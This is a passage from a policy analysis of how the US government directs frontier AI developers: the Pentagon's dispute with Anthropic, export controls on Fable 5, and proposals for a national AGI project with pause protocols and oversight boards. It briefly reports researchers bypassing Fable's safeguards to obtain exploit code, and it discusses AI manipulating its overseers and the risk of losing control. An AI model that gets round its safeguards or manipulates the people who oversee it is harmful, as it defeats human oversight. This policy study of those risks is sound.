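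A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order. But every developer trains its own models and can update them, so the Pentagon could use this reasoning to exclude any of them. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would grant one. The court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the FASCSA ban stays in force.

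The Pentagon hardly mentions China in its explanation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions Anthropic has described publicly. If the Pentagon needs dependable AI because it may have to fight China, it could buy from another company without labelling Anthropic a risk. It also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that commanders found the model useful and reliable enough.

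### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department cited foreign rivals when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

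According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had about 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Since the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

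Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence would not have denied it this particular ability. Anthropic was testing its own defence, though. Officials might also reasonably have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, since the underlying model was as capable as Mythos.

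The order's legal basis was open to doubt. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, but his order applied to every foreign national. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the user receives only answers and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred.

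Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with effort. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

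On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models but reserved the right to reimpose them. According to Spencer Fane, he cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government testers expanded early access to new models and a share of its computing power. It trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

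On the day the government lifted a ban, Anthropic thus promised testers early access, four weeks after Trump had declared such access voluntary. The cost formula above treats each lever as separate, but the government can threaten to use one to get what it can't legally require through another. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and favoured compulsory testing, so the ban doesn't fully explain its promise.

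### The GPT-5.6 request

Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported, and the company released it only to approved customers. The published accounts don't mention an order. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, describing this on 26 June as a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks. Fable was still offline that day, and OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the request because it had just seen a competitor lose its best model in 90 minutes. OpenAI connected the delay with the June executive order on cybersecurity, and none of these accounts mentions officials citing China.

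### How the forecast did

The researchers were right that the government would extend its control while leaving the developers in private hands, although officials have since discussed taking equity stakes. They were less accurate about the sequence, which looks more like improvisation than a gradual tightening. The harshest measure came in March, the testing order and the export controls followed in June, and Lutnick lifted the export controls within three weeks.

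Fear of a rival explains the export controls better than it explains the other two measures, but irritation at Anthropic's refusal to pause the release may have mattered as much as fear of Chinese spies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

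Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no public quarrel with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's. This is evidence that they were not purely pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. They seem to have been worried about hacking in general, and to have treated Anthropic more harshly because they already distrusted it. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He could have meant security, loyalty or both.

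### Paying for results

Governments could also direct developers more cooperatively, as the United States did with Covid-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. From May 2020 the government backed six vaccine candidates that used three technologies. It paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and helped manufacturers obtain scarce supplies. Pfizer turned down money for development but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The companies kept their patents and their staff. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020.

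An AI version would have officials specify a result, such as a way of guarding model weights against a foreign intelligence service, and pay any firm that delivered it. Suppose that a firm would spend c on the work, has a chance q of succeeding, and could earn m from private customers if it did. It will try if the government's payment P is large enough that

q(m + P) > c.

If a project costs a firm $200 million, has a 50% chance of success and would bring in $100 million from customers if it succeeded, the government has to offer a reward of more than $300 million for the firm to expect a profit. If three firms try independently and the government rewards every success but pays nothing for failures, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one solution and can expect to pay about $450 million.

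The formula also implies that such payments would be wasted on a better general model. The market already offers tens of billions of dollars for one, so m is very large and developers will build it whatever the government pays. Public money does more for things that customers undervalue, such as security against spies or repairs to hospital software. This design would therefore do little for a government that wanted to outpace China in raw capability, but it might be quite useful to one that feared theft.

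Paying for results was easier with vaccines because regulators could check the results in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Nobody has an equally convincing test of whether a model is safe or a data centre can keep out a determined intelligence agency, and a firm might learn to pass whatever test was used without solving the problem. Payments for results also wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because, unlike the government and Pfizer, who both wanted people to take the vaccine, they disagreed about what Claude should be used for.

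### Security, unpredictability and punishment

Defenders of direction say it gives the country most of the security of a government programme while leaving researchers at companies that can pay and organise them well. Fable is their best example. Anthropic resolved the government's complaint within three weeks, without its staff becoming government employees. A takeover would have been far slower and might have driven out the people who built the filter.

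Supporters of government direction can also quote the developers. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI when it backed the Pentagon in court. A company that calls its product dangerous should expect officials to want a say in it. Two days before the export order, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block any model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky.

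But Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and critics say that developers have none. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. His agreement was with Anthropic alone, so other developers can't tell what would get their models banned. The first emergency order is excusable, because officials can't publish criteria for dangers they discover in the week of a release. But the government had no such excuse for not offering an appeal afterwards, which would have taken little effort.

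Critics also fear that officials will punish companies for political reasons. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to reduce risk. Lin found that the Pentagon had done something like this, although the D.C. Circuit treated the designation before it as only a contract dispute. Lin's finding seems to fit Hegseth's public remarks better. Soft nationalization is especially open to this abuse because a president can use most of the powers involved alone, while a takeover would at least need money from Congress.

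The third complaint is that direction weakens the firms it is supposed to protect. CEPA argues that the June order hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift it. Rozenshtein adds that controls on weights would shut out foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault that worried the government, and would make it harder to recruit abroad. Losing those people would weaken the country in the rivalry, since its lead depends partly on them.

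Anthropic seems to have survived, since its record share offering went ahead while the Pentagon's ban was in force. A smaller developer might not survive losing its only strong product for eighteen days or its defence-contractor customers for good, and it might be unable to afford two lawsuits. Foreign customers who saw Fable disappear also have a reason to keep a Chinese or European model in reserve.

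Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic has also asked for a transparent statutory process. Both accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release, so they disagree with the defenders mainly about who should write the rules and whether a company can contest a decision.

### What the new Congress proposes

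Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Her plan, summarised in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, would make testing, which now depends on agreements and threats, a legal duty for the whole industry. Other Democrats want developers to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, supports an independent agency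 with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's.

These plans set out developers' duties to the government. To meet the critics' complaints about what happened in June, Congress would also have to restrain officials, for instance by requiring them to give reasons for their orders and letting a judge review an order within days. It could also settle whether online access counts as an export. The House bill on remote access will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless the Senate passes it first.

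Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026) that he also wants such a ban (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). The researchers of 2024 had assumed that Washington would not slow frontier development without an agreement that included China. A ban that applied only to Americans would contradict that assumption, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Trump said in September that "we're leading now over China and everyone else", and that he wanted to keep it that way.

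Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so measures with Republican support, such as tighter controls on chip exports, are more likely to pass than Cantwell's standards. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but they cannot require the reports before January.

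## A single project run by the government

Even when officials direct a private developer, its model weights may stay on company computers, where a foreign intelligence service may try to steal them. Some people who fear such theft want to move frontier AI into a national project with a guarded data centre and a government-controlled chain of command.

### From theft to state custody

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the idea famous in June 2024 with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He had written an internal memo at OpenAI criticising the company's security, and OpenAI later dismissed him, allegedly for leaking information. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his argument. AI systems had improved steadily as developers raised their "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of their methods. If this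 continued, superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. By then AI systems would do most AI research themselves, with millions of copies working faster than people. A shocking demonstration or an accident would alarm the security agencies, and the president would consider proposals that looked outrageous in 2024, including nationalising the research. The argument is partly a forecast, so a reader could agree that a frightened government would take over the labs and still think that it shouldn't.

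The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study relations with China, formally recommended the idea that November. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the government to be able to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a DX rating, which moves its orders ahead of other customers'. Dean Ball, who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote in his Hyperdimensional essay *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this could put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, and for electrical transformers, data-centre capacity and AI companies' own models, though it would not let the government seize anyone's property.

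The AGI programme soon lost its place at the top of the Commission's list of recommendations to Congress. In November 2025, the first priority was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes one for a national effort to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers "the AI tech stack", and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the main subjects of the report's 30 recommendations. The AGI programme may have survived as a lower priority, so these changes don't prove that the Commission has abandoned the idea.

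Harris and Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, give the fullest version of the argument:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage.
2. Private American labs may be close to building it, but they couldn't withstand a serious attack by a state.
3. China can wait until an American lab has nearly finished, steal the model, sabotage the lab and complete the work at home.
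4. The labs won't fix this themselves, because strict security slows research and a competitor would overtake whoever slowed down first.
5. The government has intelligence and legal powers that the labs lack, so it should take custody of the work.

"Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. Suppose that American research is L months ahead of Chinese research, and that China manages to steal each new model d months after an American lab trains it. The effective lead is then

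min(L, d).

If L is nine months and d is two, the lead is two months. Doubling L through faster research would add nothing to that lead, while raising d to nine months through better security would add seven months. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to beat China by leaving the companies alone, since faster research helps little if the rival gets a copy of the model. The formula somewhat overstates the effect of theft, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Harris and Harris accept that a country with more chips could get better results from the same weights.

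### A year of interviews

Harris and Harris investigated for 12 months and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at the leading labs, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. In November 2024 they also inspected a working AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

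The data centre had cost about $2 billion, but one of the operators described a way to disable a key part of it for less than $20,000. The head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple add-ons would have blocked the cheapest form of the attack, but nobody seems to have thought of them.

Harris and Harris's evidence about the labs is mostly testimony. A former OpenAI researcher told them about one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy the weights out unnoticed. He said management had known about both flaws for months without fixing them, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading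 Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

Protecting model weights from theft would not stop people from leaking ideas. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials said that Beijing puts pressure on such people through relatives in China, and sometimes on American citizens of Chinese descent.

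Keeping a state out would be difficult. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, sets out security levels that people in the field now use. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and Level 5 should stop their top-priority ones. An expert who works with the labs told Harris and Harris that Level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years. Level 5 would almost certainly need new buildings, because designers have to plan the shielding, isolated networks and trusted components from the start. One difficulty is that a single Taiwanese firm supplies about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, chips that monitor servers and keep working even when the server is off. An attacker who compromised that firm could get into a great many data centres.

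This evidence makes a strong case that the labs were vulnerable in 2025, but a weaker one that China had stolen from all of them. Harris and Harris call the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but most of their witnesses are anonymous and they redacted whole passages, so outsiders can't check the most alarming parts. Former attackers know what a state could do, but not necessarily what China has done. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms, phishing attacks on OpenAI's staff and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Their advice to assume that China already knows every lab's secrets is sensible for planning security, but it doesn't show that China has those secrets.

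Later evidence points to a different method, distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation which concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A company that already had the weights would have less reason to do this, which suggests that stolen weights were not freely available to Chinese industry. It doesn't rule out theft, because a Chinese intelligence agency might have the weights and keep them from commercial firms to hide how it got them.

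Distillation also calls for a different defence from theft of the weights, because a rival that can buy access to a model can copy its behaviour even if the weights are secure. A national project would prevent this only by keeping its best models from the public, or by screening customers much better than the companies have. The committees recommended sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising illicit extraction, all of which the government can do without owning or running an AI developer.

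The step from insecure labs to state custody is the weakest in the argument. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the RAND study's finding that without the government's help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. That finding supports government assistance, which is much less than custody. Harris and Harris themselves want the National Security Agency to test the labs' defences, and want officials to share intelligence about threats and perhaps subsidise secure tools. They say that the existing labs need excellent security whether or not there is a national project. This evidence supports a large public programme to protect private labs at least as well as it supports a takeover.

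A defender of custody could reply that guarding one site well is easier than guarding five. Level 5 security would mean watching employees, inspecting their phones and moving them away from San Francisco, and a company that did this alone would lose employees to its competitors. In the earlier example of four firms that each face a 10% risk of theft, a single site would be safer if its own risk were below 34%. Good security would probably keep the risk below that, although the rival could put all its spies on the same target. A law that imposed the same security rules on every lab would also prevent much of the loss of employees to competitors, but each lab would have to secure its own site.

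### Who would run it and who would pay

Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies where a project should sit. They settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and the control of nuclear materials. The intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command would support it. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project well day to day. The department would therefore supervise the project, especially its security, control of the AI and chain of command, while company experts did the research. Harris and Harris thereby concede much of Tyler Cowen's argument that officials are bad at building AI. In practice, their national project would be a partnership with private firms.

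The project's computing power would sit in one region, preferably far from any city. Harris and Harris heard from intelligence specialists that the cables between scattered sites would be too easy to attack. They think the government could quickly install three to five gigawatts of gas turbines if it exempted the site from environmental rules. That is enough to power about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at least ten times what they believed any single site had in January 2025. Nobody could hide a power station of that size, so China would know about the project from the beginning. They expect Beijing to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt America's.

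Besides securing the labs, they want American agencies to delay China's progress, and they think the project needs offensive operations against its adversaries from the first day. But they consistently say the labs should be secure before anyone tries to speed them up, because until then faster American progress may help China at least as much as the United States.

The future of the existing companies is less clear. The Commission's plan would have left them in private hands, with contracts and access to chips after the government. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a more drastic possibility, that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The owners would keep their companies, but the companies could no longer do their main work. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially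 without approval from Congress or the courts.

Harris and Harris raise the possibility of merging the labs and dividing the revenue according to their market values at the time. Private investors would keep funding much of the research and receive profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The government could hardly afford to fund the whole project itself. Analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris thought a secure project would cost considerably more.

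These terms look harder to negotiate now than they did in April 2025, because Anthropic has public shareholders who bought into a company that chooses its own products. A share of whatever officials later decide is safe to sell might be worth much less. The shareholders would probably sue, and a lawsuit could delay the project by as many months as it was supposed to save.

Staffing would also be difficult. Harris and Harris want faster and more thorough security clearances, and a wider version of the programme that lets America's national laboratories employ foreigners. They admit that some good researchers would fail the vetting. If officials treated Chinese ancestry as a warning sign, the project would also reject loyal Americans and give researchers of Chinese descent a reason to work elsewhere, possibly in China.

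### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a project less dangerous if the government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her paper draws on "semi-structured interviews" with experts in AI safety and governance, but she doesn't report how many she interviewed or what she asked them. She thanks eleven people, including her mentor, but doesn't identify any of them as interviewees. The interviews therefore add little support for her proposals, which are better judged by her reasoning and the precedents she cites.

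| Feature | What the project would do | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical teams report at set intervals, after large increases in effective compute and when listed abilities appear; protect people who dissent | CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence messages to the president |
| Pause protocols | Let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, with senior approval for longer pauses | The cord with which Toyota's workers stop a production line |
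| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts binding power over large training runs and internal uses of a model | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team scrutinise the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | The special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction |
| Geopolitics division | Have separate analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
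| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether other states are obeying limits on AI | American and Soviet experiments in measuring nuclear tests, 1988 |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work | No close precedent |

The proposal describes its pause protocols in the most detail. A worried engineer would contact one designated colleague, who would stop the training run. That colleague would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If they found the danger credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. A spy could abuse this system to delay the project, but only briefly, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers that risk acceptable.

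The board would also vote before and after a model's main training, before the project used it internally, and before anyone gave it more access. For each vote, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. Going ahead would require a supermajority.

She doubts that anyone yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, and that following her rules would delay AGI until the science improved. This conflicts with the Commission's purpose, because Congress would be funding the project to race while the board spent much of its time telling the researchers to wait. An impatient president could replace the board's members when their terms ended, or persuade Congress to weaken its powers.

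### Ball's unanswered questions

Ball mainly complained that the Commission offered almost no argument for its recommendation. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that, as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report's nearly 800 pages. He suspected that some of the authors had inserted the proposal to test how people would react. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely also looked for the evidence and found "remarkably little analysis about China's AI intentions".

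Ball wrote that anyone seriously proposing such a project would have to explain whether the government would merge the leading companies, who would choose between their technical approaches, whether their foreign employees could take part, and whether the public would ever get to use the result. He also doubted that America would win a race between governments, since China might be faster at building power stations and gathering its chips in one place.

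An advocate can fairly answer that a badly argued recommendation may still be right. Harris and Harris published a much fuller case five months later that dealt with several of these questions. They chose a department, proposed a way to clear foreign researchers, and asked for an "offramp" to bring safe applications to the market. They would say that China can concentrate its chips whether or not the United States starts a project. They point to a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion by adjusting for lower prices in China. That adjustment suits wages and construction better than imported chips, which are no cheaper for Chinese companies.

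Nobody has given a good answer to how a single project would choose between technical approaches. If officials merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, someone would have to decide which of their methods got the chips. The project could run several methods in parallel, but it would then need to preserve the disagreements that arise naturally between separate companies.

### What the Manhattan Project shows

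The Manhattan Project is a limited precedent for a government AI project. It turned published science into a weapon, but it doesn't show that a secret government programme can make the scientific discoveries as well. By the time the project began in 1942, physicists had been publishing openly about the nucleus for three decades. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported their discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and scientists in several countries published dozens of papers about it that year.

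The best reply is that AI is now at a similar stage. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and universities and companies have shared a great deal since. According to Harris and Harris, the labs expect to reach superintelligence by scaling up familiar methods and using AI to automate research, without a major new idea. If they are right, the remaining work is largely engineering, and governments have managed very large engineering projects before.

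But Harris and Harris also say that a single idea can make training ten times cheaper. Such ideas could come from anywhere, including DeepSeek, which published several of the techniques that made its models efficient. A closed project could read outside papers without publishing its own. That might work for a few years, until the best outside researchers got tired of not knowing what their colleagues inside were doing. Controlling superintelligence is an even less settled problem. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it will need scientific breakthroughs, as do Harris and Harris.

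Ball objects to the analogy for a different reason, asking in Hyperdimensional whether AGI would be more like electricity or the computer, which armies depend on but nobody thinks of as weapons. A "Manhattan Project for electricity" sounds absurd because electricity's value comes from millions of uses that no official could plan, whereas the bomb was a single device with a clear test of success. If AGI turns out to be a general tool, a project that kept it secret would lose most of the benefit. If it turns out to be a system that can defeat an adversary's defences by itself, the comparison with the bomb is much better, and the case for a national project is stronger.

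The Manhattan Project also shows that secrecy can fail. Despite strict wartime security, remote sites and military guards, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. The United States still kept its monopoly for four years, which would be an enormous lead in AI, but this was partly because the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

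### Whether one developer is easier to stop

Someone who thinks the race is dangerous might still prefer a single project, because there would be only one developer to slow down. Competing companies find it hard to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful company was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping, with no domestic competitor to set a higher one.

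Suppose that each of n companies would agree to a pause with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

aⁿ.

If four companies each have an independent 70% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is 24%. A single government project as cautious as one of these companies would have a 70% chance of pausing. Even a less cautious project would be more likely to pause than all four companies together, as long as its chance stayed above 24%.

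A single government project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, and a project that Congress had created to win that race might be less willing to stop than OpenAI or Google. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes this risk and wants to keep the analysts who track China separate from the people building AGI, because the builders have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take unnecessary risks, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

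Harris and Harris also want better intelligence about Chinese AI, partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed unlikely to be controllable. Most of the 12 current and former lab researchers they consulted on this point put the chance of losing control between 10% and 80%. Yet Harris and Harris warn against letting fear of failure hold the country back in a race with China. Anyone who held both views would find it very hard to decide when to stop, and the decision might depend mainly on whether the president had last heard a warning about losing control or one about China.

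The government can also stop private companies without owning them, as it did when its export order took Fable 5 offline. Officials would need clearer powers to stop a training run, but Congress could grant them. The argument that a single developer is easier to slow down is good if the industry is unregulated, but much weaker if every company has to obey the same order to pause.

### Secrecy and public trust

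Under a secret project, Americans would have to trust people they couldn't name with technology they couldn't inspect, and many already distrust the industry. Harris and Harris's plan would add a huge gas-fired site with exemptions from environmental law and limits on lawsuits. They report that former counterintelligence officials believe Chinese entities secretly fund some of the environmental litigation that delays data centres. Even if that is true in some cases, residents worried about noise or dirty air would resent being suspected of serving Beijing.

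Defenders can reply that private labs are already secretive. Researchers told Harris and Harris that their employers filtered what the government learned and barred them from raising concerns with officials directly. A public project could guarantee them access to the people overseeing it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a project under a defence contract could fall within the authority of the Pentagon's inspector general, who reports to Congress twice a year. The public parts of those reports must appear within 60 days. Shareholders in a private lab can't demand similar reports on its safety.

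Harris and Harris see openness about oversight as an advantage over China, because allies would find an American promise of democratic control more credible. But they favor remote sites partly because freedom-of-information requests and careless local record-keeping might reveal secrets at other sites. Congress would have to decide in advance what the project must publish, because otherwise officials could cite security to withhold nearly anything. Congress could require the project to publish its rules for pausing, its total budget and its board's votes, while letting it keep its training methods secret.

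The Manhattan Project is again a discouraging precedent. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months in 1945 and learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Most members of Congress who voted for the money didn't know what it was for.

### Who would command it

The most serious objection to a national project is that, if it works, somebody in Washington controls the most powerful technology in the world and has no domestic competitor. Harris and Harris put this as bluntly as any opponent, writing that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They call control by such a small group "a recipe for the worst kind of corruption". A leader with superintelligence might be able to run a cyberattack or a persuasion campaign without needing officials who could refuse, and a ruler whose revenue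 came from an automated economy would depend much less on citizens.

Under this proposal, several people would have to approve major decisions independently, as in parts of the nuclear chain of command. Once the AI became good at persuasion, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. Technical staff would speak directly to the overseers, and an official responsible for keeping the AI under control would have some authority over the whole project. These rules would have to be in place before the AI became powerful, because afterwards the people in charge could resist them.

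Suppose that k officials must all approve an order, and that each would refuse an improper one with probability r. If they decide independently, the order goes through with probability

(1 − r)ᵏ.

If an improper order needs the cooperation of one official who has a 30% chance of refusing, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it needs five such officials, it succeeds about 17% of the time. But if the president chose all five for their loyalty and each had only a 5% chance of refusing, it would succeed 77% of the time. The number of officials therefore matters less than who gives them their authority and who can revoke it.

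The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes comes closer to independence than most of the other safeguards. Congress would create it by law, and she suggests appointing its members much like those of the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates that board's members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may come from one party. She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but had no vote and could give only non-binding advice. Other scientists on the project petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan.

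However, her board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, not what the government did with it. She leaves the general danger of concentrated power out of her paper, although she wants a plan for responding to a coup within the project, possibly including military intervention. Such a plan might work against a rogue director, but it would be of little use if the president abused the project, because the president commands the military.

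There are two good replies to the objection that a government project would concentrate power. The first is that private labs concentrate power too, and Americans can vote out a president but not a chief executive. One researcher told Harris and Harris that AI might eventually automate so much of OpenAI's research that a single executive would control it. The second reply, which Harris and Harris make, is that a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would have no democratic checks at all, so even an imperfect American project would be preferable.

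The comparison with Xi supports a national project only if the project is needed to stop him from getting the technology first, and better security at the private labs might also stop him. The comparison with chief executives is stronger, but it ignores competition between labs. If OpenAI's leaders tried to misuse a powerful model, Google and Anthropic could use their own models to detect or resist the misuse, and the government could use its courts and police. A national project would give the government, which already controls the police and the army, control of the only frontier model too. Sharing control with allied governments would add people whom the president couldn't dismiss, but it would also create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

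## Public stakes and public ownership

A national project would put officials in charge of building frontier AI. A government can also own part or all of the companies that already build it, and the effect depends on the rights its shares carry. A passive stake entitles the government to part of the profits but leaves decisions to others. A controlling stake carries enough votes or board seats to make, or at least block, important decisions. Under full public ownership, the state is the only shareholder and appoints the managers.

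Most supporters of public stakes want to share AI's profits or put the companies under democratic control. They talk about China much less than supporters of a national project do.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

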